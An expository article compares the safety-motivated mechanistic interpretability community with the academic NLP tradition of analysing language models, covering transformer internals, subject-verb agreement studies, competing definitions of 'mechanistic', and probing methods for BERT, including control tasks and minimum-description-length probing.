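# Mechanistic interpretability and the academic NLP tradition of analysing language models

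## Who are the two communities, and what do they study?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words in a text. Engineers train it on large amounts of writing, and training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. Interpretability researchers try to work out the resulting procedure for making predictions, which nobody designed. One branch of the field examines the computations inside the network to do this.

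Two groups of researchers have developed that branch for language models. The NLP analysis community is part of academic natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, and publishes mainly at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Members of the safety-motivated community came to the subject through research at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, or through online forums and training programmes about the dangers of AI. They called their work "mechanistic interpretability", a term that has since gained several meanings.

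### The parts of a transformer

Most of the models that the two groups study are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and begins by turning each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, presented a Google model of that name whose smaller version has 768 numbers per token and twelve layers. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, each layer does two things in turn at every token position, and adds both results to the vector already there:

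vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + feed-forward output

This running total is called the residual stream. Because it is a sum, a researcher can split the model's final score for a word into contributions from each component, if they treat the normalisation steps, which rescale the vector, as fixed.

The attention output is the sum of what several attention heads produce, twelve per layer in the smaller BERT. A head moves information from some token positions to others. For each position, it computes an attention weight for every position it can draw on, and these weights add up to one. It then multiplies the vector at each of those source positions by a fixed matrix and adds up the results, scaled by their attention weights. The weights therefore determine where the information comes from, and the matrix determines which part of it the head copies.

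The feed-forward layer (many papers call it an MLP) handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to restore the original length. The numbers in the middle are neurons, and the smaller BERT has 3,072 of them per layer. Ferrando and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for these numbers, while other authors use it for any single number in a layer's output. An activation is the value that a neuron, or a whole vector, takes for a particular input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training.

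BERT is an encoder, which means that it takes in a whole text at once and every position can draw on tokens to its left and right. Devlin and colleagues trained it by selecting 15% of the tokens at random, hiding most of those, and having the model predict the originals. A decoder-only model, such as OpenAI's GPT-2, predicts each next token, and every position can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The two designs are more alike than their separate literatures might suggest. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained matched pairs of encoders and decoder-only models that differed only in the prediction task and in whether positions could attend to later tokens. The encoders were better at classifying and retrieving texts, and the decoders were better at generating them.

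Before transformers became dominant, researchers mostly worked with recurrent networks, especially the LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM processes a sentence word by word and carries forward an internal state, which has to hold any information needed for later words.

### The keys to the cabinet

A text that begins "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", because the subject is "keys", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. How does a model produce "are"?

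The example comes from *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016), which calls a noun like "cabinet" an agreement attractor. A model that matched the verb to the most recent noun would fail whenever an attractor came last, so success is some evidence that the model tracks sentence structure and not just word order. The evidence is not conclusive, because a crude rule such as "agree with the first noun" also gives "are" here. Linzen and colleagues trained a small LSTM specifically to predict whether the upcoming verb would be singular or plural. It erred in 0.83% of cases overall, and in 5.4% of those where a plural subject had an attractor as the last noun before the verb. LSTMs that had only learned to predict the next word did far worse, and the one Linzen and colleagues trained themselves fell below chance on the harder sentences.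 Later LSTM language models came close to human accuracy.

The test also works for transformers, with small changes. A decoder-only model makes its prediction at the last position, here "cabinet", so the information that the subject is plural has to get there from "keys". Attention heads move information between positions. For an encoder, *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (2019) hides only the verb in the complete sentence and compares the scores BERT gives the two verb forms.

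All this concerns what a model outputs. Four kinds of study look inside:

- A researcher with a probe, a small classifier that learns to read a property from activations, asks whether the activations at "cabinet" reveal that the subject is plural.
- In an attention study, the question is whether some head at "cabinet" gives most of its attention weight to "keys".
- A neuron study looks for individual neurons whose values differ between singular and plural subjects.
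- In an intervention, the researcher changes an activation while the model is running and checks whether "are" still scores higher than "is".

The first three can stop at correlation, and the difference between correlation and causation matters for nearly every dispute between the two communities. Suppose a doctor's records show that people who use nicotine products are in worse health than people who do not. This is a correlation, and users may differ from non-users in some other way that is causing the harm. If the doctor gets some patients to quit, and they then do better than similar patients who carried on, this intervention gives much better evidence of a cause. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) uses nicotine to introduce its method, and also asks how much of the effect depends on the way nicotine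 is taken, such as by smoking rather than through a patch. In a language model, the corresponding question is which component carries the effect of "keys" through to "are".

A probe that detects "plural" at "cabinet" provides only correlational evidence, because the information may be present there without affecting the verb. Belinkov and Glass (2018) raised this problem in their survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, where they observed that most work at the time measured correlation and suggested borrowing from causal inference. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) still sorts studies of syntax into probing and causal analysis.

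Some NLP researchers were already intervening on models' internal states by 2018, in studies of subject-verb agreement. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, trained probes to read the subject's number from an LSTM's internal states, then used what the probes had learned to alter those states during difficult sentences. The model's accuracy rose sharply. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, switched off an LSTM's 1,300 units one at a time and found two with unusually large effects. On sentences like the cabinet example, where a singular noun comes between a plural subject and its verb, the intact model chose the right verb 92% of the time. Without one of the two units, it did so 48% of the time, about what guessing would give. That unit mattered only for plural subjects, and the other had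 the same role for singular ones. Removing either made little difference on easy sentences, because other parts of the network also held the number of the most recent noun.

Finlayson and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in GPT-2. They set a single neuron to the value it would have had with a different subject, such as "key" instead of "keys", and measured how much the probabilities of the two verb forms changed. They found that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement, one of which is active only when the subject and verb are adjacent. The same intervention on attention heads showed no consistent pattern.

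Researchers still study how language models handle grammar. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) examined seven open models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters and located, for each of 67 grammatical phenomena, the 1% of units that responded most strongly. Switching those units off lowered accuracy by 7.6% on average, against 1.7% for a random 1%. The effect varied widely between models, with a drop of 20.9% in Google's Gemma and under 1% in a DeepSeek model. The units for subject-verb agreement overlapped far more with those for other kinds of agreement, such as between determiner and noun ("this key", "these keys"), than with those for unrelated phenomena.

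### Where the two communities came from

The NLP analysis community formed in response to neural networks replacing older language software. The older software relied on features that people had chosen and could inspect, such as parts of speech or word endings. Neural networks performed better but had no such features to inspect. Much of the analysis work, as Belinkov and Glass describe it, tried to find out how those linguistic concepts reappear inside the networks. One precedent dates from around 1990, when the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained small recurrent networks on artificial sentences and found that they learned number agreement.

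Researchers in the academic NLP tradition came from NLP and neighbouring sciences. In *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, their report on an early workshop, Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019) list machine learning, psychology, linguistics and neuroscience as the field's sources of inspiration. Lakretz, for example, worked at a brain-imaging centre near Paris, and the study of the two LSTM units uses the neuroscience term "grandmother cell" for a neuron that represents one specific thing. These researchers first studied LSTMs. After 2018, so many turned to BERT and related models that this work became known as BERTology.

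The safety-motivated community started with vision models. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI began publishing the Circuits thread, a series of articles that tried to explain a vision network in terms of its neurons and the weights between them. Several of them moved to Anthropic and turned to language models. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) give safety as their reason in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They write that people keep discovering harmful behaviours in large models long after training, and that reverse engineering might explain such problems or even help anticipate those of models not yet built. They began with the simplest models they could, decoder-only transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward layers, whereas GPT-3 has 96 layers. They left out the feed-forward layers partly because they had made much less progress in understanding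 them, which they called a major weakness of the work.

Others soon joined, many with no background in NLP and some with none in machine learning, according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of both groups. They came because of arguments that language models could threaten human survival. From 2021, a research training programme called MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) became a common way to enter the field.

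The two communities' motives overlap. Belinkov and Glass name safety among the usual reasons for wanting interpretable models, and Saphra and Wiegreffe credit both groups with scientific curiosity and a sense of social responsibility. But their starting points differed. An NLP researcher typically tested a hypothesis from linguistics on a model already in use, while the Anthropic team built the smallest transformers it could and tried to work out from their weights what algorithm they used.

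The main dates are these:

- **2016:** Linzen and colleagues, among others, publish the first focused analyses of linguistic structure in recurrent networks.
- **2018:** BERT appears, and NLP researchers hold the first BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on analysing neural networks for language.
- **2020:** The Circuits thread begins in March. In July the ACL's main conference has its first track for interpretability and analysis.
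- **2021:** In December Anthropic researchers publish their first circuits work on transformers.
- **2023:** Papers that call themselves mechanistic interpretability reach a major machine learning conference, as a timeline in Saphra and Wiegreffe's talk slides records. NLP researchers complain openly on social media that the newcomers overlook earlier work.
- **2024 to 2026:** The two groups increasingly share venues. Workshops on mechanistic interpretability in 2024 bring in established NLP researchers, and in 2026 the ACL's journal *Computational Linguistics* carries a survey of the subject, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), with authors from several universities and one from Anthropic.

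The two communities overlap in membership and can't be told apart by their methods, so Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers by their lead authors' networks and background. A paper counts as mechanistic interpretability, in this cultural sense, if its lead authors entered the field through that community or the AI safety circles around it, and as NLP interpretability if they have close ties to the ACL's interpretability researchers. This sorting works for most papers up to about 2023 but less well for later ones. For example, Yonatan Belinkov co-wrote the 2018 survey of NLP analysis methods and helped to found BlackboxNLP, but he is also the last author of the 2026 survey, which has "mechanistic interpretability" in its title.

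The history also comes from the academic NLP side, as Saphra had research at the first BlackboxNLP workshop, although the paper acknowledges discussions of it with Olah and Neel Nanda, two leading figures in mechanistic interpretability.

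## Who coined "mechanistic interpretability", and what does it mean now?

Chris Olah coined the term and first used it publicly in the Circuits thread in 2020. The opening article aimed to explain the "mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights". According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah has confirmed more than once that he chose the name to set this work apart from saliency maps.

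A saliency map highlights the pixels that most affect an image classifier's answer, usually by calculating how much the answer would change if each pixel changed slightly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how critics found that different methods could produce quite different maps for the same answer, and that some maps barely depended on the network's weights. Even a reliable map would show only which pixels mattered, not what the network did with them.

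Olah's team wanted to know what happened in between. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024), a paper by two philosophers, describes one of the team's results in detail. In the vision network InceptionV1, the team found a group of neurons that together detect curves. The group spans five early layers and involves about 50,000 weights. Simple edge detectors feed into detectors for lines and rough curves, which feed into the curve detectors. The team tested the neurons on artificial images to rule out that they were recognising particular curved objects. One member then set the weights of an equivalent circuit by hand, and it responded to the same images much as the trained one did.

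The contrast with saliency maps made sense in computer vision, which dominated machine learning at the time. Saphra found that more than three times as many papers at the 2020 ICML, a leading machine learning conference, cited the main vision conference as cited any ACL conference. But NLP researchers had borrowed saliency methods only occasionally and already studied mostly activations, attention and neurons. When members of Olah's group began using the name for their work on language models in 2021, it no longer distinguished that work from what others in the field were doing.

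The word "mechanism" wasn't new there either. Yonatan Belinkov's 2018 doctoral thesis, on neural networks for translation and speech recognition, used it for the algorithm a network implements internally. Saphra and Wiegreffe connect this usage to the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes from how it does so. The GPT-2 study by Finlayson and colleagues had "mechanisms" in its title months before Anthropic's first paper on transformers.

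### Four senses, four test cases

Saphra and Wiegreffe found four senses of "mechanistic interpretability" in use:

- Narrow technical: research that explains some or all of a network's path from input to output by finding causal mechanisms among its internal activations. A causal mechanism is a function that turns some variables (the causes) into others (the effects).
- Broad technical: any research that describes a model's internals, whether weights or activations.
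- Narrow cultural: any research that comes from the safety-motivated community.
- Broad cultural: any research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

Four examples show how much these methods differ. A linear probe takes only a weighted sum of the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large set. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another and measures the change in output. ROME, which Meng and colleagues published in 2022, uses patching to locate a fact in a model and then edits the weights there to change the fact.

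| | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Only with an intervention | Yes | Depends on the authors | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder | Only with an intervention | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Activation patching | Yes | Yes | Depends on the authors | Yes |
| ROME | Yes for locating the fact, doubtful for the edit | Yes | No | Yes |

Everything in the table fits both broad senses of the term, but a study that only compares a model's inputs with its outputs can fit the broad cultural sense without fitting the broad technical one. Almost every case fits only one of the two narrow senses. For example, the GPT-2 study by Finlayson and colleagues meets the narrow technical definition but not the narrow cultural one, because its authors came from academic NLP.

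In the narrow cultural sense, the same probing method can count as mechanistic or not depending on who uses it. Belinkov and colleagues trained probes on translation models in 2017, as part of the NLP analysis community. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, later told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". Only Nanda's work with probes is mechanistic in this sense, because of his affiliation. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher at MIT, wrote on social media in 2024 that the label seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

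*A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (Nanda, 2022), a widely read guide, describes the field in both technical and cultural terms. It defines mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering networks "from the learned weights down to human-interpretable algorithms". But when comparing the field with the rest of interpretability, Nanda avoids a strict technical boundary and writes that it "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. Nanda counts activation patching as mechanistic and ROME as not, while crediting the ROME paper with activation patching (others had used it in 2020). No technical definition would include a technique but exclude the paper thought to have introduced it.

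The original contrast with saliency maps has also disappeared. Mechanistic interpretability researchers now use gradients, the calculations behind most saliency maps, to estimate how much a model's internal components matter.

### What the explicit definitions require

Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition in 2021, comparing their work to turning a compiled program back into human-readable source code. This describes a goal but doesn't specify what evidence would show that someone had reached it. The organisers of the first ICML workshop on the subject, in 2024, also described it as reverse engineering, and added that researchers often pursue it by examining weights and activations. That addition made it easy to call any examination of weights and activations mechanistic.

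Some researchers have moved the other way and want a complete, end-to-end causal pathway from the model's input to its output. Few have adopted this standard, and it would exclude most early work called mechanistic interpretability. A well-known example is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated sequence. Given "ABABA", an induction head attends to the token after an earlier "A", so that the model predicts "B". Saphra and Wiegreffe consider this account incomplete because it doesn't explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern or how it gets from the attended token to the prediction. Nanda, however, classes induction heads as an end-to-end circuit, but not the curve detectors in InceptionV1, whose output is a neuron's value rather than the network's answer.

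In their 2026 survey, Mueller and colleagues define mechanistic interpretability much more broadly, as any study that aims to understand, explain or modify a network's behaviour by studying its internal components. Including "modify" means the definition covers ROME, and they list editing among the field's goals. They distinguish mechanistic from causal interpretability, which they define by interventions on a model's inputs or internals. Activation patching is both. Sparse autoencoders are mechanistic by their definition but correlational. LIME, which alters parts of an input and records how the answer changes, is causal but not mechanistic, because it doesn't examine the model's internals.

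Still, they prefer the meaning "mechanism" has in the study of causality, a chain leading from a cause to an effect. This gives researchers the definite goal of producing a graph of causes and effects that explains how the model performs a task. They therefore have a strict standard for success, though their requirement for entering the field is loose.

Philosophers have tried to settle what "mechanistic" should mean by looking at older sciences. Kästner and Crook hold that no method is mechanistic in itself, and that research is mechanistic when it combines methods as biologists do, by breaking a system into functions, assigning these to parts, manipulating the parts and revising hypotheses. By this standard, a patching experiment alone is not mechanistic interpretability, though a probe can be part of research that is. Kästner and Crook also include representation engineering, which looks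 for high-level concepts in a model's activations. Its proponents, who took mechanistic interpretability to mean the study of circuits, had presented it as an alternative.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, define the field by two commitments. It looks for the causal mechanisms behind a model's behaviour, and it mainly seeks scientific understanding for researchers and developers rather than explanations for the general public. They take "mechanism" from the philosophy of science, where it means parts and activities organised so that they produce a phenomenon. They object to a sharp division between mechanistic and behavioural research, because a well-designed test of where a model fails can rule out hypotheses about its algorithm. Such a test alone would not count as mechanistic interpretability in the narrow technical sense.

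Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a stricter definition, in which explanations must concern the model itself, refer to things that really exist in it, trace causes, and be falsifiable. The falsifiability requirement is unusual among these definitions. It would exclude any explanation of a neuron or a circuit that no experiment could count against, even a causal one.

A strict definition is hard to apply consistently. Barez and colleagues, whose survey has Saphra among its authors, require a mechanistic study to engage with a model's internals and to make causal claims based on interventions. They say an ordinary probe falls short until someone uses the direction it found to intervene on the model. Yet they also call probes one of the most widely used tools in mechanistic interpretability, and their table of methods lists sparse autoencoders as a mechanistic example, although they warn that many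 of the features these extract may have no causal role. They also devote a chapter to tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, which they concede does not meet their criteria. Covering all of this makes sense because researchers increasingly combine these methods, but the survey's own definition would have excluded much of what the field does.

### From reverse engineering to "ambitious" interpretability

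In a July 2024 talk for newcomers, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda (2024) still introduced the field as the attempt to reverse-engineer the human-comprehensible algorithms that models learn, though the looser usage was already spreading. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and elsewhere, treats probes as part of the field while noting that they detect correlations rather than causal variables.

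By 2026 the term often covers any attempt to understand or predict a model's behaviour from its weights or activations, so researchers now often call the older aim "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues describe its goal as complete causal understanding and give two of the tests its supporters propose: an explanation of a feature should predict when the feature is active, and a circuit should be both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it explains. Current tools fall far short of this for a whole model. Barez and colleagues contrast the ambitious approach with "pragmatic" interpretability, which aims for useful safety measures without full understanding. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, by Nanda, describes a whole team's move to the pragmatic approach.

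The change in the term's meaning affects how to read older texts. Someone who wrote in 2022 that mechanistic interpretability might one day reveal a deceptive model probably meant that researchers would recover the model's algorithms. A 2026 probe that flags deception may be useful, but it does not fulfil that prediction.

### Why academics took up the label

Saphra and Wiegreffe give half-joking reasons why NLP researchers adopted the term after years without it: students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "There is free pizza". The pizza refers to student societies at elite universities that discuss mechanistic interpretability and the dangers of AI over meals. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, observed in 2024 that mechanistic interpretability was the subject that most excited people who had not yet started a PhD.

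Charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where donations do the most good, have given millions of dollars for this research. *The Story So Far*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the field's total funding at tens of millions. Robert Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, says the field has attracted enormous hype and grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

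This is evidence that academics had something to gain from the label. It doesn't show how many adopted the label for that reason, and nobody appears to have counted. Many had a simpler justification, since their work already fitted one or both of the technical senses. By using the term, academics also showed the newcomers that they wanted to join their discussion. As more researchers described themselves this way, the narrow cultural sense widened into the broad one.

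### Strict or loose?

The best argument for using the label strictly is that readers would then know what kind of evidence to expect. As Barez and colleagues point out, showing that an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker claim than identifying the mechanism behind it, and researchers call their work mechanistic in both cases. The difference matters in practice. A probe for deception may raise a false alarm, and an intervention can test whether the model uses the information the probe picked up.

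However, researchers need to know where to intervene, and descriptive methods often help them find out. Sparse autoencoders are correlational, but Mueller and colleagues accept them because they can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. Saphra and Wiegreffe suspect that the drift towards the broad technical sense was unavoidable, since nobody can reverse engineer a network without first inspecting its parts. Using the term loosely does little harm in the title of a workshop or survey, but readers assessing a single result need to know whether anyone intervened on the model and what changed.

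Who was first depends largely on which sense is meant. In the narrow technical sense, NLP researchers were doing mechanistic interpretability by 2018, when Giulianelli and colleagues intervened on LSTMs. The broad technical sense also covers the early probing studies, and Barez and colleagues trace the field's history back to Elman's recurrent networks and Geoffrey Hinton's work in 1986. Williams and colleagues deliberately use the term broadly enough to include earlier and parallel work in NLP and computer vision. In the narrow cultural sense, the field's history starts with Olah, and none of this other work belongs to it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also starts with Olah, whom he credits with one of the first truly systematic attempts to understand all the pieces of a network. He admits that his years at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic colour this view.

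## What did probing find inside BERT, and how far could it be trusted?

Probing was the NLP analysis community's most common way of linking a model's activations to linguistic properties. In 2019, researchers used it to claim that BERT's layers deal with grammar and meaning in roughly the same order as older language software, and that the distances between its word vectors match the grammatical structure of a sentence. But networks with random weights, which have learned nothing about language, also scored well on many probing tests. Researchers therefore had to work out how much of a probe's success came from the model.

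### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations reveal if the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. There are four steps:

1. Freeze the model, so that its weights can't change to suit the test.
2. Run it on thousands of sentences with known answers and save the activations from one layer.
3. Train the probe to predict "singular" or "plural" from those activations.
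4. Test the probe on sentences that it did not see during training.

If the probe does much better than chance in the last step, the activations contain information about whether the subject is singular or plural, in a form the probe can read.

The simplest probe is linear. It scores each label with a weighted sum of the activations and picks the label with the highest score. Many researchers preferred a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with one or two hidden layers, in case the model encoded a property in a way that no weighted sum could recover.

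Researchers were training linear classifiers on word vectors by 2015. In 2016, two NLP groups and one computer vision group independently began to probe the intermediate layers of deep networks, according to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi et al., 2016) proposed probing as a general method for any vector that represents a sentence, and tested whether such vectors preserved a sentence's length, words and word order.

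Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, expanded this to ten tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences. In one task, the probe had to predict whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. No noun was the subject in both the training and test sentences, so the probe could not simply memorise which nouns were plural. With vectors from an LSTM trained to translate English into French, the probe was right 90.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But it also reached 82.1% with a plain average of the word vectors, which contains no information about word order. A probe could do well without any information about which noun was the subject, because in 75.9% of the test sentences the subject's number was also the most common number among the nouns.

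### A pipeline in BERT's layers

Older language software often worked as a pipeline, in which one program labelled the parts of speech, another analysed the grammar, and later ones dealt with meaning. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) looked for the same steps inside BERT. It used eight tasks from a suite built for earlier models in *Probing for Sentence Structure in Contextualized Word Representations* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019). In each task, the probe receives BERT's vectors for one or two stretches of text and chooses a label. Given the vectors for "keys" and "are", for example, it should label the first word as the subject of the second. The probe has no access to the rest of the sentence, so any information about the context has to come from BERT.

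Tenney and colleagues measured in two ways where each kind of information was located in the 24 layers of the larger BERT. In the first, the probe read a weighted average of all the layers and learned the weights during training. The average layer number, using those weights, then indicated how high up the useful information was. In the second, they trained a series of probes, starting with one that could read only the word vectors at layer 0, and gave each later probe access to one more layer:

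gain from layer n = score with layers 0 to n − score with layers 0 to n−1

Both measures showed the same general order, with parts of speech first, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The smaller BERT showed roughly the same order. Information about grammar tended to be concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread across almost the whole network.

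However, the two measures located the information at different depths. For many tasks the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, but the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy examples that a probe can label from shallow statistics. At layer 0, before BERT has processed any context, the probe already got 89% of the part-of-speech labels right. The pipeline is therefore an average over easy and hard cases, and BERT's grammatical processing can't be assigned to a single layer.

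Individual sentences often departed from the average order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the early layers labelled "toronto" as a place. At later layers, after identifying it as the thing being "smoked", the probes relabelled it as an organisation, correctly, since the word refers to a sports team. A strict pipeline could not revise an earlier decision in this way. Tenney and colleagues called their study exploratory and warned that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how BERT uses it.

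### A parse tree in the distances between words

A parse tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In a standard analysis of "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", "are" is one link from "keys" and three from "cabinet" (by way of "keys" and "to"), although "cabinet" is right next to it in the sentence. A model that represented these distances could use them to make the verb agree with "keys" rather than "cabinet".

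Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether BERT's word vectors contain such distances. Their probe is a single matrix, B, which maps every word vector into a new space. If hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors for two words, the predicted distance between them is:

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

The probe subtracts one vector from the other, multiplies the result by B, squares the resulting numbers and adds them up. Training adjusts a single B, shared across all sentences, to minimise the average difference between d(i, j) and the true tree distance over all pairs of words in each training sentence.

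Squared distances suit trees. If every link were a step of length one, perpendicular to all the others, two words three links apart would have a squared distance of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, by Pythagoras' theorem. Hewitt and Manning also found that squared distances consistently worked better.

To turn the predicted distances back into a tree, they connected all the words of a sentence using the links with the smallest total distance. They then counted how many of these links were in the correct tree, ignoring their direction. Their comparisons included ELMo, a language model from 2018 made of LSTMs that read the text in both directions:

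| What supplied the tree or the word vectors | Correct links |
|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% |
| No model: each word linked to the next | 48.9% |
| An untrained LSTM applied to ELMo's word vectors | 59.8% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| Smaller BERT, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| Larger BERT, layer 15 | 82.5% |

Nearly half of the links join neighbouring words, so simply linking each word to the next scores 48.9%. The gap of 22.7 percentage points between the larger BERT and the untrained LSTM is therefore better evidence of what BERT learned than the larger BERT's score of 82.5% alone. The gap is still only a rough measure, because the untrained network was an LSTM rather than a BERT with random weights.

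A second matrix predicted each word's depth in the tree from the squared length of its transformed vector. This correctly identified the word at the top of the tree 90.1% of the time for the larger BERT at layer 16, against 64.4% for the untrained LSTM. The grammatical information also needed few dimensions. Mapping the vectors to 64 or 128 dimensions, out of 1,024 for the larger BERT, gave trees as accurate as those from the full space.

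Other programs can extract more accurate trees from the same vectors. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared the structural probe with an equally small ordinary parser, which found more of the correct links in seven of nine languages. Hewitt and Manning had expected more complex probes to do better. A more accurate parser does not refute the narrower claim they wanted to test, that one fixed linear map makes distances in the vector space match distances in the tree.

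*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that the structural probe's distances can't represent the type or direction of each link. The polar probe in that paper adds both. Researchers have since applied the structural probe to much larger models, and *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) still follows Hewitt and Manning's training procedure, with 64 dimensions.

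### Why random networks did well

The untrained LSTM's 59.8% was part of a wider pattern. On the subject-number task of Conneau and colleagues, an LSTM with random weights reached 85.8%, only 4.5 points below the one trained to translate. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) probed LSTMs for parts of speech. The best language model reached 97.0% accuracy, compared with 93.8% for an LSTM with random weights and 89.9% for choosing each word's most common part of speech.

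An LSTM with random weights can help a probe because it still mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbours. The mixture is scrambled, but the same words always produce the same mixture. With enough examples, a probe can memorise which mixtures go with which labels.

Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation in two ways. First, they trained the probes on only 1% of the labelled sentences, which left much less to memorise. Accuracy fell to 74.5% for the random network, below the 81.8% for choosing the most common label, while the best language model still gave 94.8%. Second, they trained probes to identify the neighbouring words themselves, and here the random networks beat every trained one. Training had therefore made grammar easier to read from the activations and the exact words harder. Little of this difference had shown in the accuracy scores when the probes were trained on all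 the labelled sentences.

### Testing the probe with random labels

Hewitt and Liang measured memorisation directly, by leaving the model as it was and randomising the labels. For each word in the vocabulary they drew one of 45 part-of-speech labels at random and used it wherever the word appeared. "Cabinet" might always be a verb, for example, and "keys" always an adjective. Nothing in the model's training could have taught it these labels, so a probe can only succeed on this control task by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined the selectivity of a probe as follows:

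selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For ELMo's first layer, a linear probe and an MLP with one hidden layer gave these results:

- **Linear probe:** 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0
- **MLP:** 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5

The MLP beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real task but by 21.6 points at memorising random labels, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a great deal. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of a network during training, did not reliably raise selectivity. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 neurons to 10 raised it to 16.6 while lowering accuracy by 0.1 points.

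Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Earlier studies had found that ELMo's first layer was better than its second for parts of speech, and Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer, at 97.2% against 96.6%. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. One explanation is that the first layer makes words easier to identify, which helps a probe predict their parts of speech. A probe on an untrained network was almost as accurate as on the second layer, at 96.3%, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

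This affects how far we can trust the pipeline that Tenney and colleagues reported. They compared BERT's layers using probes with hidden layers, before control tasks existed. Their probes may have found parts of speech in early layers partly because words are easy to recognise near the input, although Hewitt and Liang tested only ELMo.

Always choosing the most selective probe can mean accepting lower accuracy, however. At finding the word that each word depends on, MLPs were more accurate than the simpler probes, and the best tuned MLP kept some of this advantage (92.8% against 91.0%). ELMo may encode some of its information about sentence structure in a way that simple probes can't read. Selectivity helps researchers interpret a probe's accuracy, but they can't identify the right probe by selectivity alone.

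### Counting bits instead of correct answers

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced probe accuracy with a measure that also accounts for the effort needed to achieve it. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have a model's activations, but only Alice has the correct labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the activations have a simple relationship to the labels, a probe can use it to keep the message short.

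Encoding a label takes −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct answer. If the probe gives 45 parts of speech equal probability, each label takes about 5.5 bits. A label needs one bit if the probe gives it a probability of 50%, and almost none at 99%.

Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the message also has to account for the probe itself. Voita and Titov used two methods to do this. In the online code, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any help from a probe. Both of them then train the same probe on those labels, Alice uses it to encode the next block, and they retrain on everything sent so far. They repeat this until Bob has all the labels:

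total bits = cost of the first block without a probe + cost of each later block using the latest probe

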